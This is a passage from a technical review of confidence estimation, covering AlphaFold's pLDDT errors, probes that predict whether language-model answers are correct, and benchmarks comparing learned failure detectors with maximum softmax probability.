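When an experiment contradicts a confident prediction, the model may have reproduced a structure from its training data. A sign of this is that the prediction resembles the closest training complex more than the new one. In one Runs N' Poses example, all four models built part of a ligand as its mirror image, although the input specified the correct form. Škrinjar and colleagues suggest that the models may have been reproducing a similar group in the closest training complex. They warn that a small chemical change can alter how a ligand binds while the models still predict the arrangement from the training data with high confidence.

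A different explanation is that pLDDT predicted lDDT accurately, but the user cared about something else. Computing the actual lDDT once the experimental structure is available can test this. If pLDDT was 92 and the lDDT is also 92, the score was accurate, even if a domain or side chain is in the wrong place.

Proteins that change shape are harder to judge. Cereblon, a human protein that some drugs target, is open when unbound and closed when bound to a ligand, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. Local distances within each domain may be correct in either form, so pLDDT could be high for the wrong one. Memorisation could also contribute, since Jumper and colleagues say AlphaFold 2 was trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, which may not be the one a user wants.

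*CONFIDE* (2025) describes AlphaFold 3 predictions with high pLDDT that differ substantially from experiment, and proposes an additional score based on the model's internal representations. That score correlated with protein folding speed at 0.82, compared with 0.33 for pLDDT. This comparison doesn't show that the new score is better at finding errors, because pLDDT was never meant to predict folding speed.

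Finally, the experiment may be unclear or may show only one of several possible shapes. Terwilliger and colleagues found a confident prediction that did not match the density map at two residues where the map was also faint, and they think the prediction could be a less common shape of the same protein. Among the side chains they examined, 20% differed from the deposited model. About a third of these were clearly wrong, and the data did not show whether the rest were. In the Mac1 study, more than 60 of 551 structures were unsuitable as references, mostly because the density was weak for part of the ligand.

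But experimental uncertainty cannot explain all of AlphaFold's confident errors. Even among residues with a pLDDT above 90, errors over 2 Å were twice as common as differences of that size between two crystal forms. This comparison may understate the gap, because the crystal-form figure includes all residues, and the flexible ones that differ most between crystals would often have a lower pLDDT.

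### How the developers advise using the scores

The developers describe pLDDT as a local measure. It can vary greatly along a chain (DeepMind, 2021), and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* recommends using it to assess confidence within a single domain. A high average pLDDT for a whole protein is therefore not evidence that its domains are correctly placed relative to each other.

Abramson and colleagues warn that AlphaFold 3 can predict compact structure in regions that have no fixed shape. It usually gives these regions very low confidence, so checking the scores can expose the error even when a structure looks plausible. They also caution that running the model repeatedly does not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. Repeated predictions could therefore agree on one shape even when the protein has several.

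Terwilliger and colleagues advise treating even very confident predictions as hypotheses and confirming structural details by experiment, especially details that involve something the prediction left out. AlphaFold 2 does not model ligands, so a pLDDT of 95 for the residues around a binding pocket does not show that a drug will fit there.

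## Correctness predictors for language models

A correctness predictor estimates whether a language model's answer to a question is right. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. It gives each token a probability, but these probabilities depend on wording as well as content. A model that consistently names Canberra as the capital of Australia may still divide its probability between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra", so a free-form answer has no direct equivalent of maximum softmax probability (MSP).

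Most correctness predictors are probes, small models that take a language model's internal activations as input. Others are made by fine-tuning the language model itself. Both need access to the model's internals, so the recent studies below use models with public weights.

### Training a probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes that predict success from the question alone:

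1. They give the language model a question with a known answer and store one layer's activations at the question's last token.
2. They let the model answer and compare the result with the known answer, which gives a correctness label.
3. They average the stored activations over the questions the model got right (μ₁) and over those it got wrong (μ₀).
4. They score a new question with activations h by its position along the line between the two averages:

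score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where w = μ₁ − μ₀ and μ is the midpoint of the two averages.

Suppose each question had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. A new question with activations (2.5, 4) would score 0.5, which puts it slightly on the side of the right answers. The score ranks questions but is not a probability.

This probe has little capacity to fit individual examples, and it needs few of them. Training on about 160 labelled questions gave robust results, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on the full set of 48,540. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the layer using 10,000 questions reserved for that purpose, so the choice did not inflate their results. The greater risk is that the two averages differ in something other than correctness, such as topic.

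Other probes take the activations at the end of the answer as input. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic regression to these activations in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Such a probe can use information from the answer, but it can't save the compute needed to generate one.

### Fine-tuning the model to predict its own success

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known early predictor, P(IK), in 2022. It is the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model estimates before proposing one. According to Azizian and colleagues' literature review, Kadavath's team fine-tuned the model on a variety of tasks. When they trained it on only one task, its performance on others fell but remained decent.

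*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) groups P(IK) with methods that train a classifier on activations, because its score comes from the model's activations for the question. The classifier is a probe if the rest of the network stays frozen. Fine-tuning also trains the rest of the network to make its activations more useful for the prediction, so many more parameters can overfit.

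A predictor that leaves the language model unchanged can outperform one that fine-tunes it. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, compared three predictors on an unfinished version of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. Linear probes had an average AUROC of 58.1% over six benchmarks. A predictor fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network's weights, reached 67.6%. A small transformer that read the frozen model's activations at every layer reached 78.9%. The transformer is larger than a linear probe, which may explain some of its lead.

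### The benchmark for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps, called a trace, before they answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues collected 347,496 traces from six such models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained estimators on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets and tested them on six other datasets, which covered mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The training datasets included questions from the same fields. The table gives AUROC (in per cent) and expected calibration error (ECE, in points) for eight of the estimators, averaged over models and test datasets.

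| Estimator | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YVCE | The model's stated confidence | 60.3 | 27.9 |
| PHSV | Activations, one part of the trace at a time | 59.8 | 19.7 |
| TLCC | Token probabilities | 63.9 | 17.8 |
| SFHS-Conv | Activations along the whole trace | 65.3 | 16.5 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | Activations, with parts linked in order | 65.9 | 15.4 |
| GNN-SR-Transformer | Activations, with parts linked by logic and meaning | 65.6 | 17.5 |
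| ETTIN | The text of the trace | 67.2 | 16.0 |
| ETTIN-HGA | The text and its division into parts | 67.0 | 14.8 |

ETTIN has the best AUROC and ETTIN-HGA the best calibration. This is weak evidence for the persistent trade-off between the two measures that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe. ETTIN's AUROC is only 0.2 points higher than ETTIN-HGA's, while each method's AUROC varies by 3 or 4 points between language models. The two methods with the lowest AUROC, YVCE and PHSV, are also the worst calibrated. A trade-off did appear during development, when tuning for AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues tuned the trained estimators on a combination of the two measures.

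More importantly, all the methods are weak. Even ETTIN ranks a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. Using activations brought no advantage over using the text, and elaborate graph networks did no better than a simple convolution. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest that the activations they used, which summarise each part of the trace, may not hold enough information.

Calibration varies widely between datasets. On MMLU-Pro and BBH, two collections of difficult general questions, observed accuracy followed confidence fairly well. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, high-confidence answers were correct barely more often than low-confidence ones for nearly all methods, even though training had included 1,000 questions from another medical exam.

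### Errors the probe misses

An average over datasets can hide differences between kinds of error. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted wrong reasoning traces by whether the model could still have reached the right answer. They used two sizes of the reasoning model Qwen3 and 35,854 hard mathematics problems. From selected points in each wrong trace, they let the model continue 8 or 16 times and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

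For each point they then took the highest share found there or later in the trace. If this value is above 10%, the trace is still recoverable. They defined three kinds of failure:

- A capability gap is unrecoverable from the start, before the model has written anything.
- A near miss stays recoverable at every point, although the trace ends in a wrong answer.
- A PIT starts out recoverable and becomes unrecoverable partway through, for instance after a sign error.

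Suppose the shares of continuations that succeed from five successive points in a trace are 50%, 0%, 38%, 0% and 0%. The trace is a PIT that becomes unrecoverable at the fourth point. The zero at the second point does not count, because 38% of continuations from the third point succeed.

Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether each trace's final answer was right. They counted a wrong answer as missed if the probe's final score was at least 0.5. All values are percentages except ECE, which is in points.

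| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps missed | 71.7 | 79.7 |
| PITs missed | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Near misses missed | 49.0 | 46.6 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 81.4 | 80.9 |
| ECE | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The high miss rates partly reflect the cut-off, because wrong answers were the minority. But the cut-off is the same for every kind of failure, so it can't explain why the probe misses far more PITs than near misses.

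Differences in the problems and traces explain much of the gap between PITs and near misses. Subhnil and colleagues controlled for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best recovery rate measured from the start. The gap then fell from 34.9 to 12.5 points on the 8B model and from 22.4 to 3.7 points on the 4B model.

The probe's training also matters. Its labels record only whether the final answer was right, so a near miss and a hopeless attempt (a PIT) get the same label. A near miss may still waver between a right and a wrong answer, while a PIT may have settled on a wrong argument and look as settled as a correct trace. To test whether the same activations could support a different ranking, Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on them, using recovery rates as the targets for wrong traces. On the 8B model, the original probe scored a random PIT above a random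 near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the new probe. The two probes also differ in design and training schedule, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Calibration can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the share of answers that are right at each score. If 1,000 traces score 0.80 and 800 are right, the probe is perfectly calibrated at that score, whether the other 200 are near misses or capability gaps. The difference matters to an engineer who plans to retry low-scoring answers. The probe flags about half of the near misses, which another attempt might fix, but on the 8B model it passes four in five capability gaps, which probably need a stronger model or a person.

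The probe may also have lacked information about late mistakes, because for about half the traces, the activations stored for the final step came from an earlier one. This flaw may have affected the attempts to find where a PIT became unrecoverable. On the 4B model, a probe trained to find that point came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always picks a point a fixed fraction of the way through the trace.

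### A general signal or cues from the questions

Researchers disagree about what correctness probes detect. A language model might represent its chance of being right in the same way for every subject, in which case a probe trained on trivia should also work on law. Or the probe might detect topic, format or difficulty. For example, if short questions about famous people are easier than long ones about obscure treaties, a probe could score well on a mixture of the two by recognising the kind of question.

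Such cues account for part of the results. When Subhnil and colleagues controlled for five variables, including trace length, difficulty and problem source, their probe's AUROC fell from 81% to about 73%. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 77% to 78%. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 88.1% in predicting whether a model would solve programming tasks, compared with 65.7% for prompt length. Prompt length therefore can't explain most of that result, but all 444 tasks came from one benchmark and may share other cues.

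The strongest evidence for a general correctness signal comes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, who trained a probe on trivia questions and tested it on other datasets without retraining. Across six language models, they compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with classifiers that used a numerical summary of the question's text. The probe's AUROC was 5 to 18 points higher than the best alternative on matching cities to countries, and 10 to 22 points higher on the birth years of notable people. A text classifier was slightly better on the trivia questions, but its advantage disappeared on new datasets, which suggests that it relied more on cues specific to trivia.

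The same probe was close to chance on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, but beat the alternatives by 28 to 39 points on simple sums. The result on sums conflicts with Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' conclusion that factual and arithmetic correctness may be separate signals. The probe may detect how familiar a question is. A model is more likely to get a person's birth year right if that person appeared often in its training data, and familiar small numbers are easier to add, but a word problem can be hard even if every word in it is familiar.

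Azizian and colleagues trained and tested probes on seven datasets and found that the probes mostly failed to transfer between them. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer to other datasets. The cosine similarity between probes' weights was above 0.7 for two of the factual datasets but below 0.5 for most pairs. Probes with more similar weights tended to transfer better, but similarity accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC fell on transfer.

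In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one dataset had an AUROC of 39% to 66% on others, while joint training on several raised it to 73% to 91% on instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. A jointly trained probe may still have learned a separate cue for each dataset rather than a general signal of correctness. Azizian and colleagues tested this by leaving the test dataset out of training, and performance fell substantially. When they included that dataset, the shared probe did almost as well as one trained on it alone.

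Cho and colleagues also have good evidence that probes can detect more than difficulty. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, which pairs right and wrong answers to the same question, so topic and difficulty are the same within each pair. The probes scored 80% to 97% on new questions from that dataset. However, the researchers supplied the answers, so these scores show that a probe can separate true answers from false ones, not that it can catch the model's own mistakes. The probes outperformed output-based methods on common misconceptions but only matched them on ordinary questions.

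How well a probe transfers to other datasets can depend on the language model as well as the data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much more accurate a probe was than always giving the more common label. For a Llama model, the margin was 18.9 points on the training dataset and 15.2 points on the others. For Gemma and Qwen models, the average margin on other datasets was negative. These figures may exaggerate the loss of signal, because a probe that still ranks answers well can lose its margin if its cut-off no longer fits.

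A probe that transfers from one task to another may not transfer in the reverse direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict the outcome of a model's check on its own answer. A probe trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another had an AUROC of 93.4% on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia reached only 58.7% on the sentence task.

These results are more consistent with a signal shared across related factual tasks than with a universal one. The benchmark by Khanmohammadi and colleagues also weakens the case for activations in particular, because its text-based estimators ranked answers at least as well as probes did on datasets that neither was trained on. However, those estimators used whole reasoning traces, while the text classifiers that transferred poorly from trivia used only the questions.

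### Errors in the grader

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark automatically, but free-form answers may need another language model to judge whether they match the reference. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used GPT-5-nano for this and list its use as a limitation of their benchmark. A predictor trained on the grader's judgments learns to predict those judgments, including the mistaken ones.

Even a small grader error rate matters when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the grader misjudges a random 5% of both right and wrong answers. The grader marks 140 answers wrong, but 45 of them, almost a third, are right. A predictor that separated right from wrong answers perfectly would have an AUROC of only 84% when measured against these labels.

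Consistent grading mistakes are harder to notice than random ones. If the grader rejects "four" when the reference answer is "4", the predictor may learn to give low scores to numbers written as words. Test labels from the same grader contain the same mistake, so learning it raises the predictor's measured AUROC.

Subhnil and colleagues found that their labels marked some correct answers wrong because the model had written "true" where the reference said "yes", or because the reference gave the answer to a true-or-false question as a letter. Correcting these labels lowered the miss rate for capability gaps on the 8B model from 79.7% to 77.9% and raised AUROC by at most 0.4 points. The probe had still learned from the uncorrected labels, so these small changes do not show how much training on accurate labels might have improved it.

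### Updates to the language model

A probe depends on the exact activations of the model it was trained on, and companies often update their models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, then updated the models and applied the old probes unchanged. These probes detected properties such as harmful requests and personal data, not correctness.

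Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by five points or more in 1.9% of 840 tests. It fell that much in 43% of tests after fine-tuning with LoRA and in 54% after LoRA training on a quantized model. Probes for personal data were the most fragile. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary probes deteriorated after models were fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, but not as much after quantization.

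Duan recovered most of the lost performance by retraining the probes, so the information was usually still present in the updated model. In a further test, realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Realignment may not work as well for correctness, because an update can turn a model's wrong answers into right ones, whereas it doesn't change whether a prompt requests personal data. If an update improves a model's chemistry, an old correctness probe may keep giving its chemistry answers low scores even after realignment.

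Liu and colleagues tested correctness predictors by training them on an early version of OLMo 3 and applying them to later versions from the same training run. The table shows average AUROC in per cent for predictors trained on the model after 200,000 steps.

| Predictor | 200,000 steps | 800,000 steps | 1,400,000 steps | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on frozen activations | 76.4 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
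| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 67.4 | 61.3 | 58.3 | 56.8 |

Liu and colleagues explain that LoRA's added matrices fit the weights they were trained with, and stop fitting as those weights change. They take the other predictor's stability as evidence that the relation between activations and success does not depend on particular weights. A simpler explanation is that that predictor learned which questions are difficult, since hard questions tend to stay hard throughout a training run.

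Another of their experiments fits that explanation. They added random noise to the weights of the 800,000-step model, which cut its average success rate from 49.8% to 29.2%. The transformer predictor's AUROC dropped by less than three points, to 76.0%, but its estimate of the success rate fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, leaving it about 16 points too high. Someone who checked only AUROC would have concluded that the predictor still worked.

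## Benchmarks that compare learned estimators with plain softmax confidence

Most results come from researchers testing their own estimators, often on a few familiar datasets and sometimes without comparing them with maximum softmax probability (MSP). Two 2022 studies compared many scores without including one of their own. They measured performance differently, but both found that no learned estimator reliably beats MSP. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found much the same for methods that improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They then proposed and tested a training method that makes MSP more useful.

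### One test for four research fields

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that researchers in four fields try to detect a classifier's errors but rarely compare results. The fields are failure prediction, selective classification, uncertainty estimation and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and each has its own metrics and baselines. ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence method all train an extra output to indicate uncertainty, but nobody had compared the three.

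The benchmark covers 13 scores. Besides these three, it includes MSP, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, the largest logit, and several scores that average 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout. The classifiers are convolutional networks and a vision transformer (ViT). They were trained on six datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the wildlife-camera photographs of iWildCam, the tissue images of CAMELYON, and BREEDS, which groups ImageNet photographs into broad classes. Jaeger and colleagues tested them on four kinds of image:

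- familiar images from the same source as the training data
- known classes in an unfamiliar form, such as a new breed of animal or tissue from another hospital
- images with 15 types of artificial corruption, each at five strengths
- images that belong to none of the training classes, so that every prediction is wrong

These benchmarks rank confidence scores by AURC, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all cut-offs, rather than by AUROC, because some methods change the classifier as well as the score. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors and its score has an AUROC of 90%. A new training method adds 50 more errors but gives them the lowest scores. If the old errors rank as they did before, AUROC rises to 95%, although the classifier now makes twice as many errors. AURC counts the extra errors because the system still accepts them when the cut-off is low.

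Jaeger and colleagues also report accuracy and AUROC, which a reader needs to tell whether a better AURC comes from the classifier or the confidence score. They corrected the AURC calculation as well. ConfidNet's published code let the error rate drop to zero at the end of the curve, which favoured methods that give many predictions the same top score.

### Plain softmax against three learned scores

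The table shows part of the results for convolutional networks. Each number is the AURC multiplied by 1,000, so it gives the average number of wrong predictions per 1,000 accepted. Lower is better.

| Test images | MSP | MSP averaged over 50 dropout passes | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 95.8 | 101 |
| iWildCam, unfamiliar form | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 100 | 88.8 |
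| BREEDS, familiar | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 9.71 | 11.0 |
| CAMELYON, familiar | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 33.8 | 4.08 |
| CAMELYON, unfamiliar form | 143 | 151 | 132 | 282 | 218 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar form | 230 | 217 | 232 | 241 | 376 |
| CIFAR-10, familiar | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.22 | 5.39 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 88.8 |
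| SVHN, familiar | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 7.27 | 5.68 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that none of the published methods beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. But that baseline consists of two scores, plain MSP and a dropout-averaged version, and they count whichever did better. In the 12 tests without new classes, ConfidNet had a lower AURC than plain MSP in five, but a lower AURC than dropout-averaged MSP in only two. This matters to an engineer with limited computing power, because the averaged version needs 50 passes per image and ConfidNet needs about the equivalent of two.

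On iWildCam, ConfidNet's AUROC was only 70.8%, compared with 89.1% for MSP, even though their classifiers were about equally accurate (76.0% and 76.2%). In theory, ConfidNet can still learn to copy MSP when it has too few training errors, but this result shows that it can do much worse in practice. The cause is unclear. ConfidNet may have underfitted, since Jaeger and colleagues trained it for only five epochs on iWildCam, plus three of fine-tuning, compared with 200 and 20 on CIFAR-10. However, an even shorter schedule worked well on CAMELYON.

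ConfidNet's narrow loss to MSP on CIFAR-100 seems to come from the difference in classifiers. For each score, Jaeger and colleagues used validation images to decide whether to train the classifier with dropout. They used dropout for ConfidNet, whose classifier was 73.3% accurate, but not for MSP, whose classifier was 75.1% accurate. In a separate experiment on numerical precision, MSP had an AURC of 77.4 on a CIFAR-100 classifier with 73.3% accuracy, apparently the one trained with dropout. ConfidNet's lower AURC of 72.7 is therefore an improvement on the same kind of classifier.

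### Where a learned score won

ConfidNet's strongest results against MSP are on CAMELYON. Its AURC was half that of MSP on familiar images and 132 versus 143 on unfamiliar ones, with no difference in classifier accuracy. Its AUROC on familiar images was 95.6%, versus 89.2% for MSP. Results on this dataset varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of the usual five. They give no measure of the spread, so the smaller gain on unfamiliar images could be due to chance.

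Deep Gamblers did even better on familiar CAMELYON images, partly because its classifier was more accurate (96.3% against 94.0%). On unfamiliar images, its AURC was 218, far worse than MSP's 143. An engineer who compared the two learned scores only on familiar images would have chosen Deep Gamblers, the one that failed on images from another hospital.

DeVries and Taylor's method came first on familiar CIFAR-10 images, at 5.22 against 5.23 for dropout-averaged MSP. Its AUROC matched plain MSP's at 93.7%, and its classifier was slightly more accurate, so this result is not evidence that its confidence output ranks predictions better.

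ConfidNet had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for both familiar and corrupted images. This agrees with what Corbière and colleagues reported in 2019. Dropout averaging had a better AURC because it made the classifier more accurate, raising accuracy on familiar CIFAR-100 images to 75.5%. AUROC is more useful to an engineer who must keep an existing classifier, since it measures how well a score ranks that classifier's errors, while AURC is more useful to one who can replace the whole system.

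In tests on images from new classes, Jaeger and colleagues excluded the classifier's errors on familiar images, so that only images from the new classes counted as failures. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best on images from a completely different dataset. Learned scores had isolated successes. For example, DeVries and Taylor's method led narrowly when a CIFAR-10 classifier was given images of house numbers (420, against 421 for the largest logit and 429 for MSP).

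Jaeger and colleagues did not test ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers or DeVries and Taylor's method on the vision transformer, the more modern network in their benchmark, so their finding about learned scores applies only to small convolutional networks such as VGG-13 and ResNet-50.

### How a baseline or an estimator can look worse than it is

The vision transformer revealed a rounding problem that can make MSP look weak. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which can't represent values extremely close to 1. If the other classes have a combined probability of one in a billion, the MSP is rounded to exactly 1. Thousands of predictions can then tie for the top score, so MSP can't rank them.

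On CIFAR-10, rounding in the softmax reduced the AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 94.9% to 85.9% on the transformer tested by Jaeger and colleagues. The effect was small on their convolutional networks. They recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a constant before the softmax. If a paper reports a nine-point gain over MSP on a very accurate transformer, this rounding may explain the entire gain.

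Jaeger and colleagues also found a form of overfitting in ConfidNet's procedure. Corbière and colleagues had kept the weights from the training pass with the best AUPR-Error on validation images. Jaeger and colleagues had only 1,000 validation images, on which a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.3% accuracy makes about 57 errors. With so few errors, validation performance fluctuated from one pass to the next, and keeping the final weights gave better test results.

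In another experiment on CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues used validation images to set a cut-off for ConfidNet's scores that would keep the error rate among accepted predictions at or below 15%. The cut-off met this limit on new images similar to the validation set without calibration of the scores, but it began to fail as they corrupted the images more heavily.

### The same question on medical images

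Hospitals are an obvious place for such estimators, and Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores on six medical datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Colon tissue | 9 tissue classes |
| TissueMNIST | Kidney cells | 8 cell types |
| OrganAMNIST | Abdominal CT | 11 organs |
| RSNA | Chest X-rays | Signs of pneumonia or none |
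| BUSI | Breast ultrasound | Normal, benign or malignant |
| EyePACS | Retinal photographs | Sight-threatening diabetic disease or not |

The scores were MSP, ConfidNet, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and five others, including TrustScore and DOCTOR. TrustScore compares an image's distance to training examples of the predicted class with its distance to examples of other classes. DOCTOR uses all the softmax probabilities instead of only the largest.

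Bernhardt and colleagues disagree with Jaeger and colleagues about the metric, and avoid risk–coverage curves because an ensemble can have a better curve simply by making fewer errors. They use AUROC and the share of errors missed when the cut-off accepts 80% of the correct predictions. They also trained all the classifiers with the same dropout setting wherever possible, so that a difference in training would not be mistaken for a difference between scores.

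None of the other eight scores consistently beat MSP. For example, ensembles of three networks raised accuracy on OrganAMNIST from 90.2% to 92.1%, but across the datasets they were no more reliable at identifying the remaining errors. TrustScore worked on several datasets but did poorly on TissueMNIST and RSNA, where the network's features separate the classes less clearly. An AUROC above 75% was achievable on every dataset, so confidence scores do help, but on most datasets the share of errors missed remained very high.

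The two studies used opposite metrics, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. MSP's better performance is also less likely to be due to a particular way of counting classifier accuracy.

However, the medical study is a limited test of ConfidNet. Bernhardt and colleagues did not fine-tune the main network when they trained ConfidNet, so they seem to have used only the first of its two training stages. Corbière and colleagues had found that this stage alone did not improve on MSP on CIFAR-100. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more architectures, but left out ConfidNet because training it required too many resources.

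Some of the datasets also provide little evidence. BUSI has 780 images, a fifth of them for testing, so a classifier with 74% accuracy makes about 40 test errors. On BUSI and EyePACS, Bernhardt and colleagues found no settings that gave one of the methods, a classifier based on distances to class centres, competitive accuracy.

They make no claim about whether methods they did not test, including future ones, can beat MSP. Their result is also about consistency across datasets. A score that helps on four datasets and hurts on two is not a safe default, but it could still be the right choice for a hospital whose data resemble the four where it helps.

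### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs can make errors harder to find

Researchers often present methods for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs as steps towards more reliable confidence in general. Zhu and colleagues tested whether these methods also help find errors on familiar inputs. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a 110-layer network. The "errors" columns show how well a method separates right from wrong predictions, and the "unfamiliar" columns show how well it separates familiar images from six collections of unfamiliar ones.

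| Method | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, unfamiliar | CIFAR-100, errors | CIFAR-100, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 90.1 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 74.2 |
| Largest logit | 85.0 | 91.1 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| Energy score | 84.7 | 91.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| ODIN | 79.5 | 91.1 | 69.0 | 76.6 |
| LogitNorm training | 88.8 | 94.3 | 79.6 | 82.5 |

Every method that beats MSP at detecting unfamiliar images is worse at detecting errors. On CIFAR-10, the energy score, which combines all the logits, gains about one point on unfamiliar images but loses more than five on errors. LogitNorm, which limits the effect of logit size during training, has the best trade-off but is still worse than MSP at detecting errors on both datasets. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet.

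For example, suppose a two-class network gives one photograph logits of 10 and 9 and another logits of 4 and 0. The largest logit ranks the first photograph higher (10 against 4), but MSP ranks the second higher (0.98 against 0.73). The first photograph's large logits indicate that it contains features the network has learned well, but they are so close that the network barely separates the two classes.

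Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing the best possible rule for each task. For avoiding errors, it is the hospital's 1 − c rule, which accepts an image if its most likely class is probable enough. To detect unfamiliar inputs, a system should accept an image x if

p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) > (1 − π) / π

where π is the share of inputs that are familiar. If π is 0.9, the system should accept any image that is more than one ninth as likely to occur among familiar images as among unfamiliar ones. A lesion that looks half benign and half malignant may be common in the training data. The rule for unfamiliar inputs accepts it, while the rule for errors sends it to a dermatologist. A score that follows one of these rules closely must therefore sometimes break the other.

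Calibration methods harm error detection by lowering confidence in correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Label smoothing does this, and so does mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced the AUROC for detecting errors from 90.1% to 86.2%, even though it made the network slightly more accurate.

### Improving the classifier instead of adding an estimator

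Zhu and colleagues then proposed training the classifier so that MSP ranks its predictions better. Their method looks for a flat minimum, a set of weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. They reason that a prediction that stays correct under such changes probably has a wide margin over the other classes, which should separate it more clearly from incorrect predictions.

The method combines two existing techniques. In each training step, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights θ a small distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most steeply:

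ε = ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

Sharpness-aware minimization shifts the weights θ by a small amount ε that raises the loss, calculates the gradient at θ + ε, and uses it to update the original weights. This steers training towards regions where the loss stays low even after such a shift. The other technique, stochastic weight averaging, averages the network's weights from different points late in training. The finished classifier is the usual size and its confidence score is the ordinary maximum softmax probability (MSP), so it needs no extra computation at run time.

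On the 110-layer network, the method raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 90.1% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.9% to 87.4% on CIFAR-100. Calibration error fell from 3.8 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and from 15.0 to 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. The method also largely removed the drop in AUROC that Zhu and colleagues had seen late in ordinary training. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AUROC rose from 79.9% to 85.2%.

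Zhu and colleagues tested their own method, and its advantage varied. With a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, AUROC rose only from 86.5% to 86.9%. For detecting unfamiliar images with the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network, AUROC fell from 74.2% to 72.9%. Their theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage either, because it bounds the classifier's expected loss, not how well MSP ranks errors.

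Zhu and colleagues report a higher AUROC for training that finds a flat minimum than for ConfidNet on VGG-16 classifiers, 93.6% against 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% against 87.2% on CIFAR-100. They copied the ConfidNet figures from earlier papers, so the two methods scored different classifiers, and the CIFAR-100 difference is small. An engineer could also combine the methods by attaching ConfidNet to a classifier trained to find a flat minimum. Zhu and colleagues did not test this combination, which would show whether a learned estimator still adds anything once the classifier's own confidence has improved.

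### When an added estimator can know more than the classifier

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) reduces everything the network has computed about an image to one number. A learned estimator can do better if some images with the same MSP are more likely than others to be classified correctly, and if the estimator can distinguish them.

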